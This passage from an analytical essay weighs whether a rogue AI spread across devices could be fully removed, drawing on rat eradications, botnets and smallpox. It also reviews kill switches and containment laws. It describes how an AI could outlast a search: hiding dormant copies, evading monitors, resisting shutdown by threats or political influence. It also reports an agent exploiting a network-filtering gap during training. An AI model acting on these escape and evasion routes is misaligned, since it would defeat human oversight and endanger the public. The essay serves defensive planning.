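But suppose that one copy in 1,000 is on a drive in storage, and that the search finds every device except those drives. The first search has the same miss rate as before, but the next three find nothing new. This leaves 200,000 copies, and only a different kind of search would reduce that number.

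Devices can also be missed in batches, for example because one company hides a warehouse or one erasure program has a fault. If the 200 million devices are in 100,000 groups of 2,000, and each group has a one-in-a-million chance of being missed as a whole, the average is still 200 surviving devices. But the expected number of missed groups is only 0.1, so the chance that no device survives rises from effectively zero to about 90%. When the operation fails, about 2,000 devices survive.

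If devices tend to escape together, the target of 2.6 in 10 billion is too strict, but the true miss rate is also harder to know. A trial on ordinary office computers could give a nearly perfect score and still provide no information about the warehouse.

Attempts to clear islands of rats suggest that real misses come in batches. In August 2011, conservationists dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait from helicopters on Henderson Island in the South Pacific. Staff stayed for three months and saw no rats. In March 2012 a visitor saw one, and the population later recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000, about the same as before the poisoning (National Geographic, 2016). *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* (Amos, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) compared the genes of rats caught before and after the operation and estimated that 60 to 80 had survived. The poison had therefore missed roughly one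 rat in 1,000.

The survivors weren't resistant to the poison, and genetic tests showed they hadn't come from another island. Independent reviewers found no flaw in how the team carried out the operation.

Amos and colleagues report that 578 of 719 rodent eradications on islands, about 80%, succeeded. Most of those islands were smaller than Henderson, which makes success easier, but teams have also cleared much larger ones. If each rat had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of surviving, poisoning an island with 75,000 rats would almost never work. The most likely explanation for the success rate is that an operation usually reaches every rat, and that when it doesn't, many survive for the same reason.

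The evidence from computers is more mixed. Conficker, a worm, or program that copies itself from one computer to another, began infecting Windows machines in November 2008. It turned them into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. Defenders took over the internet addresses that the infected machines contacted for instructions, so each attempt at contact revealed a machine that was still infected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed records of these contacts in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years.

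About 15% of the internet addresses with a newer infection, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker records over the same six weeks. A day-by-day comparison, which avoids some counting errors, put the overlap at 6%. Both infections were rare, so even 6% suggests that the same neglected machines were infected repeatedly. Asghari and colleagues concluded that existing clean-up efforts generally did not reach the owners of these machines. Countries with national centres to help people clean their computers did no better than others.

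However, the number of infections in each country fell by a fairly constant percentage each year, with a median of 37%. If a large share of the machines had been impossible to reach, the decline should have slowed as the easier ones were cleaned. The infected machines in those six years therefore look slow to clean rather than unreachable. At that rate, though, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

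### Restarting every computer at once

*Environments for killing AIs*, a 2013 forum essay, contains an early version of the single-survivor argument. It describes a scenario in which every government agrees to switch off all the world's computers at the same hour. Governments announce the time on television and in leaflets to every home, and enforce it with police and a power cut. People then restart each computer from a government disc that removes the AI, and reconnect the internet only afterwards.

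The essay predicts that the plan would fail. Hospitals have their own power supplies, so some of their computers would stay on. Gamers would reload saved games from infected memory sticks. Others would refuse to take part because they suspected a conspiracy. Even with excellent coordination, the restart would take days, and the AI might have paid somebody to install a copy later without telling them what it was.

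These misses are clustered because each one affects a whole kind of device or owner. There would also be many of them. If there are 2 billion computers and one owner in 1,000 ignores the order, 2 million computers miss the restart. If a tenth of those held a copy, 200,000 copies would survive.

Reinfection after a restart has happened on a small scale. The Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker* reports that several organisations cleaned computers of the Conficker worm, restarted them and found them infected again. The project responded with a tool to protect machines from infection as well as one to remove the worm.

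A reader of the essay objected that if an AI could survive all this, killing one seemed impossible in general. The essay's definition of killing partly answers the objection, because it includes removing an AI's ability to be a threat. By that standard, the hospital computers and memory sticks would defeat the plan only if the AI could use them to recover. The thought experiment makes a convincing case that some copies would survive, but it mostly assumes that the AI could then recover.

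### From a survivor to a return

For one missed device to undo the whole operation, all of the following have to be true:

1. The device holds a usable copy.
2. It can run the copy or pass it to a machine that can.
3. It gets a connection to other machines, or a person carries the copy to one.
4. The AI finds machines it can break into.
5. It escapes notice until it has spread too widely to stop.

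#### A usable copy that can run

A missed device is a survivor only if it holds a usable copy, and it might instead hold a damaged file or one piece of a divided model. Dividing a model makes it fragile unless the AI has stored duplicates of the pieces. If ten devices each held a different tenth and workers had an independent 90% chance of finding each device, the chance of all ten pieces surviving would be one in 10 billion. With enough duplicates, the AI could lose most of the devices and still have every piece.

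Many devices that can store a large model lack the memory or speed to run it. An AI divided among many consumer devices, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario, might run only with excessive delays, and it would have needed access to all those devices beforehand. But a surviving device doesn't have to run the model itself if it can reach a better computer.

#### A connection

The Danish shipping company Maersk recovered from a cyberattack in 2017 with the help of one surviving server. Malicious software called NotPetya spread through the company's network and did most of the damage within seven minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019). It destroyed 49,000 laptops and disabled the main and backup versions of the company's directory, the database of users and computers that staff needed to restart the network. Staff then found another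 copy on a server in Lagos, Nigeria, which a power cut had kept offline during the attack.

Staff removed the server's drive and flew it to Copenhagen. Using it cut the recovery time by as much as four weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), which reports a talk by Adam Banks, the security chief who led the recovery. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cites a journalist's reconstruction and repeats a well-known version of the story, in which the server was in Ghana. Banks and his successor, Andrew Powell, both said it was in Lagos.

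The server supports the single-survivor argument because one complete copy of a file is as good as the original, even if every other copy is gone. NotPetya also left more computers working than a removal operation could allow. Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked, or about one in 440. NotPetya's designers may not have been trying to reach every machine, but it could spread freely through the company's network.

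However, Maersk needed much more than the Lagos drive to recover. An administrator knew what the drive was, a company jet collected it, and 10,000 people from outside firms joined Maersk's staff in rebuilding the systems. Maersk also still had backups of other data. Even then, the business took three months to get fully back online.

A copy of a rogue AI on an unplugged drive would rarely find helpers like these, but it might need only one person to plug in the drive, and that person wouldn't have to know what was on it. Once running on a good enough computer, the AI could do much of the rebuilding itself. The need for a connection is therefore a real obstacle for a drive in a drawer, but much less of one for a laptop that its owner will soon put back online.

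#### Machines to break into

When the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw that the worm exploited, but a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. A later version also spread through USB devices and shared folders with weak passwords. A returning AI would probably find vulnerable machines too, unless people secured them before reconnecting the network.

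#### Escaping notice

Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers, and on 25 April they used those servers to uninstall Emotet from all the infected computers. Emotet returned almost ten months after the January operation, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*.

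Security staff noticed Emotet's return almost at once. Computer Weekly reported that the first signs appeared on the evening of 14 November, and by the next day Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, had infected emails to study. Even so, CenturyLink's *Emotet Redux* counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries after the return. Defenders also watched most of the machines infected with Conficker contact them every day for years, and the machines stayed infected. The last premise therefore requires more than is necessary, because the AI could return in full view if people were too slow to act.

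The Emotet botnet came back through another botnet, TrickBot, not from a computer that the police had missed. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, first spotted its return when TrickBot's servers told infected machines to download a new version of Emotet. The people behind Emotet still had the software, and they had partners who could supply machines. Kimberly Goody of the security firm Mandiant had warned at the time of the takedown that such partners could rebuild it. Removing Emotet from every infected computer would therefore not have prevented its return. A rogue AI could similarly return from a copy in a backup or in the hands of someone who wanted it back.

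Conficker is the best evidence against the single-survivor argument. Nearly a million machines stayed infected but didn't restore the botnet, because they depended on outside instructions and defenders blocked the addresses where the machines looked for them. Defenders had to keep blocking new addresses, because infected machines tried 250 a day at first and a later version generated 50,000 a day. Two small errors in March 2009 let the attackers update part of the botnet, but they later abandoned it. An AI would be harder to neutralise in this way because a running copy can make its own decisions.

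#### What the premises do to the odds

Let r be the chance that a survivor leads to a return. The chance of no return is then about e^(−Mqr). If each of the last four premises holds for one survivor in ten, independently of the others, r is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

For 200 million copies, this raises the miss rate that gives a 95% chance of no return from 2.6 in 10 billion to 2.6 in a million, a 10,000-fold increase. The operation that missed one device in a million would leave 200 surviving copies on average, but it would have a 98% chance of preventing a return.

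The one-in-ten figures are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. The premises also tend to be true of the same devices. A server that can run a large model usually has a fast connection as well, so multiplying the averages could greatly underestimate r.

The risk also grows over time. If each surviving device has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing the AI to return, 200 survivors have a 2% chance of doing so in the first year and about a 33% chance over 20 years, assuming the devices last that long.

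### How people knew that smallpox had gone

The World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last known natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the WHO declared the disease eradicated. No other human disease has been eradicated.

Officials waited at least two years after the last known case before they certified that a country was free of smallpox, and they kept looking for cases during that time. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, calls the two-year period arbitrary but, as it turned out, cautious. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, staff found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. No such gap in any country came close to two years.

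National authorities searched for unreported smallpox cases, examined people for pockmarks and offered rewards for information. They wrote a detailed report, and then a commission of independent experts visited the country and went wherever it thought necessary. The WHO chose outsiders because people might have suspected its own staff of wanting a particular answer.

Waiting two years was enough to confirm that smallpox was gone because the virus could survive only by continually infecting new people and making them visibly ill. It had no animal host, infections without symptoms were rare and didn't spread, and nobody carried a latent form that could flare up years later. Health officials had given up on eradicating yellow fever worldwide after learning in the 1930s that animals carried that virus. A dormant copy of an AI is much like a latent infection, so two years without any sign of the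 AI would be far weaker evidence that it was gone.

The smallpox campaign also had a less demanding goal than destroying every copy of the virus. Some experts wanted laboratories to destroy all their stocks, but checking every freezer in every country was "impracticable and unenforceable", so the WHO defined eradication as the end of the illness, not the virus. An outbreak in Birmingham, England, in August and September 1978 was associated with a university laboratory that was working with the virus. Officials treated it as they would a case from abroad, and it didn't threaten the programme. Smallpox is therefore a precedent for stopping something from spreading while people knowingly keep copies of it.

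### How people knew that the rats had gone

The South Georgia rat campaign is a closer match because it aimed to kill every rodent. Ships had brought rats and mice to the island, a British territory near Antarctica, over two centuries. Clearing them took a decade and cost £10 million, according to *Stowaway rats eradicated from British island territory of South Georgia* (2018).

The island was too big to bait in one season, so the team cleared it one area at a time. Martin and Richardson explain in *Rodent eradication scaled up* that this was possible because glaciers running down to the sea separated the areas, and rodents couldn't cross them to return to cleared land. The team treated 128 square kilometres first, checked that the method had worked, and baited the other 940 in 2013 and 2015. Helicopters dropped bait in overlapping strips over the places with the most rats, and workers spread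 it by hand inside the abandoned whaling stations.

Because nobody could prove directly that the last rat was dead, the team gave any survivors time to breed and then looked for them. The abstract of *Rodent eradication scaled up* reports no sign of survivors by July 2017, 28 months after the last baiting. An expedition then searched for six months with three trained dogs and more than 4,600 detection devices, such as sticks that show tooth marks. The Government of South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands reports that it found no rodents.

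The one scare came in October 2014, when staff found a rat's tracks in fresh snow near the island's main base, three and a half years after the baiting there. Two ships had unloaded cargo within days of the discovery. Martin and Richardson judged that the rat had probably come ashore from one of them, because rats rarely live that long and year-round monitoring had found no others. The team quickly spread more bait around the base and saw no further sign of it.

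The tracks show that a late discovery needn't mean failure if people are still watching and can respond. A better plan than restarting every computer at once may be to divide a network into sections, as the glaciers separated the rats, then clean one section at a time and keep it disconnected from the rest. But someone could carry an infected drive between sections, just as a ship could carry a rat past the glaciers.

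### An adversary that can wait

Surviving rats become easier to detect as they multiply. On Henderson Island, females have about six pups every few months, and the young can breed at two to three months old. A few dozen rats that nobody could find therefore grew into a population of tens of thousands, which was hard to miss. A dormant copy of an AI can survive without multiplying, so waiting may not reveal it. A single copy is also enough to start again, because it doesn't need a mate.

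An AI that knew how people planned to search could also place copies of itself in the kinds of device they were likely to overlook. The average miss rate for all devices would then understate the chance of missing those copies, which might be close to 100%. The rats on South Georgia, by contrast, carried poisoned pellets back to their stores because they did not know what the pellets were for.

This matters much less if people lost control by accident. Many copies might remain, but none would be trying to outlast the search, so finding nothing after waiting and looking would be better evidence that none were left.

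Waiting is also risky for the AI. A copy that isn't running can't follow events or change its plans, and updates may fix the software flaws it could have exploited. Its drive may fail, or the owner may throw it away. A simple program could watch for a good moment to restart the AI, but that program would have to run on a working device, where inspectors might find it.

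## Whether complete removal is necessary

The smallpox campaign stopped a disease even though laboratories still held the virus. People fighting a rogue AI could likewise try to stop it from doing serious harm and accept that a few copies might remain. They would probably finish sooner than if they tried to destroy every copy, but they would depend on their defences for as long as any copy survived.

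### The case for removing every copy

Eradication has to succeed only once, whereas defences against a surviving copy have to keep working for as long as it exists. A stored model stays as capable as it was while computers keep getting faster, so a very large model that barely runs on a current laptop may run comfortably on one bought ten years from now. Meanwhile, people will find it harder to justify the cost of watching for the AI after years without any sign of it.

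A returning AI might also do better the second time. Gruetzemacher suggests that it could have learned from its failed attempt. A copy saved before the attempt wouldn't have learned this, but it could probably read about what went wrong once it was online.

The argument for complete removal is most persuasive if the AI could do permanent harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. If one surviving copy could cause any of these, people would have reason to accept enormous losses to remove it. But Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. Someone who wanted eradication whatever the losses would have to explain why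 a single copy could get past every later defence.

### The case for accepting less

Restrictions on power and networks hurt people for as long as they last. Gruetzemacher warns that the damage could grow significantly if eradication is slow. Keeping networks off for an extra year to look for one last copy of the AI might kill more people than that copy would.

Destroying the rogue AI's last copy also wouldn't protect people from other AIs, since published models would probably match its abilities within a year or so. The forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also work against AI directed by criminals or hostile states, and against AI that anyone can download.

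A dormant copy may even become less dangerous with time. Faster computers would make it easier to run, but developers will keep building better models that defenders can use against it.

The choice therefore depends mostly on how capable the AI is compared with the people and systems defending against it. If it is no more capable than other models in use, people can treat surviving copies much like ordinary malware. If it is far more capable than anything else, defences may fail and eradication matters much more, though it would also be hardest to achieve.

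### Containment first

Under Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, people contain the AI before they try to remove it, so they can postpone this choice during the emergency. He divides the measures into three classes.

| Class | Scale | Examples against an AI that resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to one data centre | closer monitoring, isolating a particular system |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | closing groups of data centres, cutting networks, disabling robots |
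| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | cutting electric power, stopping factories |

People should use a class of measures only when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the measures would. Against an AI that resists, they should keep each restriction until someone verifies that the threat is gone. For accidents, he prefers something like the automatic halts in stock-market trading, which start without approval and are easy to reset.

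Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI may not depend on such infrastructure.

Lifting all the restrictions before the AI is eradicated would bring back the danger, but he thinks people can begin to recover once it is contained. They might restore electricity, for example, but keep networks and consumer devices disconnected. He also suggests restarting data centres, and possibly other computers, in a restricted "safe mode" until technicians have checked them.

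### Could containment last indefinitely?

Leaving the restrictions in place would neutralise the threat only while people obeyed them. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to stay quiet, which would strongly tempt people to restore the networks. After five quiet years, the burden of the restrictions would be obvious to everyone, but there would be no way to tell whether the AI was still there.

Every country would also have to stay disconnected, even though one that reconnected early would regain online banking, trade and industry while its rivals went without. If each of 200 countries independently had a 1% chance of reconnecting in a given year, the chance that all of them stayed disconnected for that year would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The 1% is invented, and countries would influence one another, but a worldwide ban would need a great many governments to keep making the same unpopular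 decision.

A shutdown of all networks therefore seems unlikely to last. Narrower restrictions, such as compulsory inspections of large data centres, have a better chance because fewer people would lose out.

Containment could be temporary if people used the time to replace their equipment. Gruetzemacher considers replacement nearly certain to remove the AI but doubts that people would choose it. Replacing the world's computers would take years, and few societies would wait that long to reconnect. The replacements might also be compromised if the AI had altered the computers that design or program new chips.

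### Three lesser goals

#### Controlling large computing sites

Barnett and colleagues think it would be fairly straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI that runs only in data centres. They don't know whether it is feasible to shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers. They suggest research into cutting parts of the power grid, electromagnetic weapons and cyberweapons, but don't claim that any of these would work.

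People could concentrate on data centres and tolerate copies of the AI elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to imposing controls at data centres, such as switches that turn off the chips. They hope to exempt consumer computers from their plan to halt dangerous AI development, but would reconsider if advanced models had already spread or if dangerous AI needed very little computing power.

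An AI confined to home computers would lose most of its speed. The laptop that ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced less than one token a second. A million such laptops, each running its own copy, would produce 210,000 to 720,000 tokens a second. The AI would still be slow at work that has to proceed one step at a time, because no single copy would run any faster, but it could do many separate tasks at once. A smaller model would run well on an ordinary phone, so controlling data centres makes much more sense against a very large model than against a small one.

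The AI might also try to rent computing power. Barnett and colleagues suggest identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job sites. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence, Axios reported. An AI that took over a server with such chips would no longer be able to use them when the licence expired. The think tank says engineers would need to strengthen existing versions of the technology, and that countries would have to agree to put it in all the most advanced chips.

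#### Making machines harder to re-enter

If some copies remain, people can try to protect the machines those copies would need. Barnett and colleagues suggest large-scale searches for security flaws before an AI can exploit them, and publicity campaigns to persuade people not to cooperate with a rogue AI.

Gruetzemacher would rely where possible on physical and mathematical limits, which even a superintelligence can't break. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could have a physical shutdown mechanism that no hacker could override. An AI would then have to use less reliable methods, such as persuading people to help it. He thinks this uncertainty might deter an AI from attempting a takeover, although that assumes the AI weighs its chances.

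He wants experts to draw up an exhaustive list of the conditions that would keep an AI controllable, but doesn't know which organisation could manage such a large task. Like an inventory of devices, the list might have gaps that nobody noticed. Partial success would still be useful, because each protected machine is one fewer for the AI to use. By contrast, an eradication campaign that removes 99% of the copies leaves the AI able to restart.

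#### Rebuilding essential services separately

People could replace only the equipment they need to survive and never connect the new equipment to the old. A country that gave 1,000 hospitals 500 new computers each, for example, would need 500,000 computers, which is less than the world now produces in a day. Water companies, food distributors and emergency services would add to that number, but the total would still be far below the billions of devices in use.

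Moving the data would be harder than making the computers. The hospitals' patient records would be on old drives, and every transfer could bring something else across. Staff might also connect the two networks for convenience, as people often do with systems that are supposed to be separate. New hospital computers also would not stop the AI from attacking people by other means.

Separate services would make other measures easier to use. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order drastic containment if they know that people can survive it. He would start with food supplies, which researchers have already studied. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy similarly propose that any service a superintelligence provides should have a basic version that works without it, because leaders might otherwise not dare to switch the AI off.

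### A switch in every device

The emergency switch that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want in every device would work roughly as follows:

1. The authorities send an emergency signal by radio or over the internet. A device also acts by itself if it stops receiving a regular message that all is well.
2. The device enters a safe mode that locks out the AI and lets the owner carry on working.
3. The device deletes the AI's files or makes them inaccessible, either at once or after a separate order.
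4. The device watches for network activity from copies that may have survived nearby.

The switch could be part of a separate component between the main processor and the drive, where software on the processor couldn't bypass it. The component would check programs against a trusted list and block any that weren't on it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy hope this would prevent reinfection.

The scheme needs nearly universal adoption. If 1% of the world's 21.1 billion connected products had no switch, 211 million would be unprotected. Governments couldn't fix this quickly by regulating new products. If devices lasted ten years, about half would still lack a switch five years after the rule took effect. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think that reliably detecting a superintelligence on an unprepared device is most likely impossible, so people would have to destroy any older device they couldn't retrofit,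 whether or not it was infected.

False activation is another risk, because a device that acts when a message stops would also act if a solar storm or a broken transmitter interrupted the message. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy say that owners would notice no difference in safe mode. If they are right, a false alarm would do little harm beyond interrupting legitimate AI services, but nobody has tested this on billions of devices. Waiting longer before activation would prevent some false alarms but would also give a rogue AI more time. Gruetzemacher recommends that the system disconnect by default if someone tampers with an emergency circuit breaker. This is safer against an AI but could be dangerous in a hospital.

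A signal that every device obeys would also be a very valuable target for attackers. A hostile government that learned to imitate it might disrupt another country's computers, and an AI might cause false alarms until people demanded that the switch be removed. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would store keys in separate hardware and have important services use many interchangeable keys, so that a stolen key would be less useful and easier to detect. They also want engineers to publish the chip designs, in case an AI has hidden a flaw in them. These precautions are sensible, but every device's security would then depend on the new hardware.

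Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect an AI to resist by disabling the switch, threatening to destroy humanity if anyone uses it, or moving to technology that people can't reach. They think its easiest option would be to influence politics so that people gave up the switch voluntarily. Automatic activation might defeat an AI that killed or bribed the operators, but it wouldn't help if a government had legally abolished the switch.

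### What companies and governments had built by late 2026

The halt systems in use are much narrower. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, which can stop its research models from producing output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the software refuses the job's requests. The order can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

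CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that when the kill switch stops a job, the job's other code may keep running but can't get more output from a model. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used the switch or how many stops were false alarms.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop a job. In September an OpenAI agent in training exploited a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the expected automatic stop didn't happen, and staff, confused about whether to intervene, ended the run two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. In August OpenAI had already said that staff should pause an activity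 unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

Control Room is one of several protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It also says the July incident showed why isolation alone isn't enough. These protections could help prevent an escape or stop one early. But a copy on someone else's computer could run without Control Room's permission, so Control Room couldn't remove an AI that had already spread.

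Other companies' tools have similar limits. Axios reported that in an Anthropic test with 40 simulated attacks, monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, which works only where the agent needs them. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called in September 2025 for kill switches built into groups of AI servers, because software protections are designed on the assumption that the hardware is secure.

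In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

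The companies would carry out the orders, so the government wouldn't have a switch of its own. They would also have to preserve the model's weights, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Keeping the weights would help investigators, but strict eradication would require destroying them, so the bill is a containment measure. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and models that companies don't offer to others. The July break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

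Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that officials were more likely to misuse it, and that companies might meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His objection about speed is persuasive for an AI that has already spread, but weaker for one still on its developer's servers, because the bill would require the developer to have a working shutdown method ready.

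### Using an AI to remove an AI

People might also use software to remove the copies. Vermeer describes a "hunter/killer", a specialised AI that would delete the rogue one. He also describes "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would spread to as many machines as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI.

A hunter/killer would need enough ability and freedom to defeat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. Restrictions that made the tool safe could also make it lose, and supervision by another AI might weaken it in the same way. Gruetzemacher likewise thinks that a hunter/killer would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting.

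The hunter/killer could have much more computing power than the rogue AI, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable. People would lose this advantage if they had already destroyed their large computing sites.

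Digital vermin would have to keep changing to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would have a built-in off-switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional. Without one, people might have to remove the vermin from every machine afterwards.

Vermeer still considers these tools more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown. He suggests using them first and cutting the internet afterwards to limit whatever remained of the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher would save them for eradication, because they can't immediately cut an AI off from the infrastructure it needs. In either case, people would need an independent way to check the results, so that they weren't relying on one AI's report that another was gone.
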